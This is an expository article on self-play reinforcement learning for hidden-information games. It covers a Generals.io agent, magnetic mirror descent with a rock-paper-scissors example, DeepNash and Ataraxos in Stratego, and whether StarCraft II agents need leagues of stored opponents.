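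A mixture may also not always be necessary. Straka and Schmid's agent, described in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, reached first place on a public leaderboard without a population of opponents.

An outside opponent added to the training mixture can no longer serve as an independent test. Leenders and colleagues had enough bots to train on some and hold back six for testing. Without those six, flat PPO's perfect record against TMA would have looked like real strength. Nearly every StarCraft II project uses the built-in AI for comparison, so a team that trains against it needs another test.

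## Strong play from self-play without stored opponents

Vinyals and colleagues justified AlphaStar's league partly by arguing that "discovering novel strategies is intractable with naive self-play exploration methods". Two newer agents, for the strategy game Generals.io and the board game Stratego, became superhuman by playing only their current selves. Both games, like StarCraft II, hide much of the board from each player, so hidden information alone doesn't make a league necessary.

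### An agent for Generals.io

In Generals.io, two players fight over a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each starts with one cell, the general, and loses if the opponent captures it. In each half-second turn, both players simultaneously move an army from one cell to a neighbouring one. When armies meet, they cancel out one for one and the larger army keeps the remainder. Land produces new units every 50 turns. Castles produce them faster, but capturing one takes 40 to 50 units, so players must weigh growth against safety, much as in StarCraft. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, though a scoreboard shows both sides' total land and army.

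Straka and Schmid presented their agent in June 2026. A single network with 15 million weights plays both sides of every training game, so each game provides experience from both players' points of view. The reward is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and a game that reaches 2,048 turns counts as 0. The training uses no human games and no snapshots of past versions.

An untrained network almost never finds the enemy general on a full-size map, the same problem that stopped the StarCraft II agents of 2017. Straka and Schmid solved it by starting the two generals 2 to 6 cells apart and widening the distance over five stages until it reached 17 to 28 cells. The agent moves up a stage when it wins 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moves at random. It never trains against that opponent.

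Three parts of the method should keep the agent from cycling or settling on one narrow plan:

- A bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the available actions, discourages it from dropping any option completely. The bonus shrinks to about an eighth of its initial size during training.
- The algorithm, PPO, limits how far one update can move the policy.
- The deployed network is a running average of the weights from training. After each iteration, the average keeps 99.9% of its old value and takes 0.1% from the newest network.

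The running average of the network's weights somewhat resembles fictitious play, where the average policy approaches equilibrium even though the newest one keeps cycling, but averaging the weights of two networks isn't the same as playing each of them half the time. Straka and Schmid expect the averaged network to retain skills against opponents that the newest network no longer meets. From 4,000 iterations onward, it beat the newest network at every checkpoint of three large runs. Its lead averaged 65 Elo points and was 32 at the end. The average mainly covers the last thousand iterations, or about four hours of a seven-day run, so it can't replace an archive of early versions.

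### Results against humans and bots

The agent played on the game's public ladder for two months in 2026 and ranked first in all ten weekly standings. The table shows its record, including some later games against the two strongest humans and an unranked series against zero v3.

| Opponent | Won | Lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All humans | 877 | 192 | 82% |
| Humans rated 100 or above | 110 | 48 | 70% |
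| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 74% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64% |
| Human.exe, a scripted bot | 13 | 0 | 100% |
| zero v3, a learned bot | 22 | 1 | 96% |

*Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026) reports that both top humans knew their opponent was a bot. One of them, Mithraaaa, whom players consider the best of all time, had 256 games against the same unchanging network to find and exploit a weakness. This was a better test of robustness than AlphaStar's anonymous games. The agent also won 12 of the 15 games it played against these two after the two months, so there is no sign that they had found a reliable way to beat it by then.

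But these were ordinary ladder games, and no one paid the players to look for weaknesses or trained an exploiter against the agent. Straka also reports that the agent had fallen from first to second place by the time of writing, when other people were already building on the published code.

Training took seven days on four H200 graphics processors, or 672 processor-hours. ROA-Star, Tencent's StarCraft II agent, used about 307,000 processor-hours on older, slower processors. Most of the reduction comes from the game itself, which Straka and Schmid rewrote to run on a graphics processor. Their version can simulate up to 43 million turns per second if the players move at random. The agent still needed a lot of experience. The settings in the paper imply about 80 billion decisions, of which it trained on the quarter with the largest surprises, while Straka reports 260 billion. AlphaStar's longest-trained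 main agent used roughly 95 billion, not counting repeats.

### The earlier agent and its pool

The same developers had used stored opponents to train their previous agent, zero v3, which learned first from 16,320 human games and then through reinforcement learning. In early trials, when it played only against its latest snapshot, it always became extremely aggressive. This was enough to reach the top 100, but players who knew how to defend could beat it.

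The developers then added rewards for leading in land, army and castles, and trained the agent against opponents drawn at random from a pool of three snapshots. When the agent won more than 60% of its games against the pool, a new snapshot replaced the oldest. The resulting agent reached the top 25. Straka thinks most of that improvement came from the rewards, not the pool.

The new agent won 22 games against zero v3 and lost one because of a connection failure. But the two agents have different types of network, and the new one had over 500 times as much experience, so the result is weak evidence about the value of stored opponents. Straka attributes the old agent's narrow style to too little experience. That could also explain why the main agent in Tencent's small StarCraft II league settled on early attacks. More experience may replace some of the variety that stored opponents provide,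 but nobody has trained the new agent with a pool of them for comparison.

It did compare rewards. After 24 hours, runs with extra rewards for army and land were 150 Elo points ahead of runs with only the win-or-loss reward. After 48 hours, the lead had fallen to 90 points. The simple reward is slower at first, and it worked because the developers had time to wait.

MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes a study by Max Rudolph and colleagues of games with hidden information. In more than 7,000 training runs, methods based on fictitious play and the double oracle algorithm did not outperform well-tuned general-purpose methods such as PPO, contrary to a long-held assumption that algorithms based on game theory would clearly win. The researchers measured exploitability as well as strength, which makes this the best direct evidence against pools of stored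 opponents, but the benchmark games were far smaller than StarCraft II.

### A penalty in place of a pool

Instead of averaging over past policies, researchers can change the learning rule so that the newest policy itself approaches equilibrium. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum*, introduced a method of this kind, magnetic mirror descent. Its update is

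π_{t+1} = argmax_π [ Σ_a π(a) Q_t(a) − α KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (1/η) KL(π ‖ π_t) ].

Q_t(a) is the average result of action a when both sides otherwise play the current policy π_t, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With the first term alone, the new policy would be the best response to the old one, which in rock-paper-scissors leads from Rock to Paper to Scissors and back to Rock. The last term keeps each step small, and a larger η allows larger steps. The middle term pulls the policy towards a reference policy π_ref, which stays fixed while the opponent changes.

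In this example, a learner starts with 60% Rock, 20% Paper and 20% Scissors, η is 1, and the reference plays each move a third of the time. The table shows how the newest policy changes with and without the pull. It lists the percentages for Rock, Paper and Scissors, with the exploitability in brackets.

| Updates | No pull (α = 0) | With pull (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60, 20, 20 (0.40) | 60, 20, 20 (0.40) |
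| 5 | 9, 74, 17 (0.64) | 28, 39, 33 (0.11) |
| 10 | 9, 5, 86 (0.80) | 34, 32, 34 (0.03) |

With small steps alone, the learner still cycles from Rock to Paper to Scissors and becomes more one-sided as it goes. If the pull is strong enough for the step size, the learner spirals inward instead. Near the equilibrium, each update in this example removes about a quarter of the remaining distance. Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues proved that the distance also shrinks by a constant factor in a broad class of games with hidden information. Fictitious play converges much more slowly, even in rock-paper-scissors.

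The example is favourable because the reference happens to be the equilibrium. If Rock's win over Scissors counted double, the equilibrium would be 25% Rock, 50% Paper and 25% Scissors. With the same reference, which plays each move equally often, the learner would stop at 37% Rock, 39% Paper and 24% Scissors for α = 1, with an exploitability of 0.13. For α = 0.1, it would stop at 27%, 50% and 23%, with an exploitability of 0.03. The stopping point is a quantal response equilibrium, in which players favour better moves but still sometimes choose worse ones.

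A weaker pull ends closer to the true equilibrium but needs smaller steps to prevent cycling. The natural solution is to start with a strong pull and large steps, then reduce both. *NashDreamer* (2026) notes that no convergence proof is known for magnetic mirror descent when α shrinks or the reference changes during training. The existing proofs also assume exact updates, while updates to large networks are only approximate.

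When the reference policy is uniform, magnetic mirror descent's pull toward it is equivalent to an entropy bonus, and PPO's limit on each update does roughly the same job as the term that keeps the new policy close to the current one. Straka therefore regards the Generals.io agent's training as magnetic mirror descent in practice. On this view, much of what the literature calls naive self-play already includes a weak defence against cycling, and the outcome depends on how well researchers tune it.

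### From DeepNash to Ataraxos

Both large tests of the idea used Stratego, a board game in which each player arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece's type stays hidden from the opponent until it fights. There are more than 10^33 possible arrangements.

DeepMind's agent DeepNash learned Stratego from scratch in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Its reward includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* describes three repeating steps: add the penalty to the game, train the agent until it has solved the changed game, and use that solution as the next reference. Because the reference changes, the agent doesn't have to stop at a compromise with its starting point.

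Google DeepMind (2022) announced that DeepNash had reached an all-time top-three ranking on the online platform Gravon. It won 42 of 50 games there. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) object in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that most strong players had left the site by then and that the opponents didn't know they were facing a bot. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

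Their own agent, Ataraxos, did much better. Its reference policy for moves picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. Both the pull towards this reference and the size of the updates shrink during training. When the researchers reduced the pull too slowly, the agent remained weak. When they reduced it too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, but its play lost variety, it stopped learning, and it often became easy to exploit. The method still needs careful tuning, but researchers tune a few numbers instead of managing a population of agents.

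Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. Niemeijer received an extra $100 for each win. He knew the agent would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness and exploit it again. AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* has recordings of all the games.

This result isn't due to self-play alone, because Ataraxos also searches before each move. It guesses the hidden pieces, plays out possible continuations and adjusts its policy for that one decision. In Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the game, the trained network won 50-game series without search against three of the four top-ranked players, by 29–17, 36–12 and 26–21, with a few draws in each. The narrowest win was against Niemeijer. The agent then beat him 31–14 using search, although he already knew its style.

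Ataraxos's search can also overfit to a copy of the agent, because it assumes that the opponent plays like Ataraxos's own network. When Sokota and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the search close to the network's original choice, the agent's rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733, below the 2,095 it had without search.

Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, whereas Sokota and colleagues estimate that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million. Ataraxos also needed about a thirtieth as many games as DeepNash. The two agents differ in too many ways to attribute the improvement to the form of the penalty. Neither team compared its method with a league.

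### Whether StarCraft II needs a league

One similar project for the original StarCraft is *Pluto*, a program for StarCraft: Brood War in which a single network, trained by self-play, plays all three races without scripts. In matches, Pluto chooses its opening based on its earlier wins and losses against the same opponent. This helps in a long series, because an opponent who has learned to beat one opening may face another, but it doesn't show how the network was trained. Pluto's repository contains test releases but no rating, match results, or information on whether the training opponents were current or past versions, so the project is not yet evidence for or against strong play without stored opponents.

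The other games differ from StarCraft II in ways that favour simple self-play. Generals.io offers at most 4,761 actions per turn, many of them illegal, compared with about 10^26 in StarCraft II. Its games aren't much shorter in decisions, since the agent's games against itself last about 730 turns. The more important difference is probably that Generals.io has only one kind of unit, and in Stratego every player has the same pieces from the start. Neither an entropy bonus nor a limit on update size is likely to make a StarCraft II agent start building an air force if it has never built one.

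Past snapshots don't solve that problem either. AlphaStar relied on human games for it, and these may also have damped cycles. Its penalty for moving away from the supervised agent has the same basic form as the pull in magnetic mirror descent, with human play as the reference. But the penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so the convergence proof for magnetic mirror descent doesn't apply to AlphaStar.

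That would help explain why naive self-play, which also had the penalty, was almost as strong as AlphaStar's mixture of current and past opponents. Tencent's results with TStarBot-X also support this explanation, because its moving penalty, which resembles the changing reference in DeepNash, improved the league more than better exploiters did.

The same AlphaStar experiment is also the best argument for keeping past opponents, because naive self-play led to much more forgetting despite the penalty. However, DeepMind did not test shrinking the pull and the update size together, which Sokota and colleagues consider essential.

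OpenAI Five reached superhuman play in the team game Dota 2 without training on human games. Straka and Schmid point out that it also kept past opponents in its training and used detailed hand-written rewards. Its success shows that this mixture can work in a game closer to StarCraft II in complexity, but not that the past opponents were necessary.

Strong play in games with hidden information therefore does not always require a league, but whether it does in StarCraft II remains open. To find out, researchers would have to train the same network with and without stored opponents, tune the penalty separately for each, and then train new exploiters against both. The exploiters are needed because an agent can beat the best humans and still have an undiscovered weakness, as KataGo did before anyone found the ring attack. No StarCraft II project appears to have published such a comparison.
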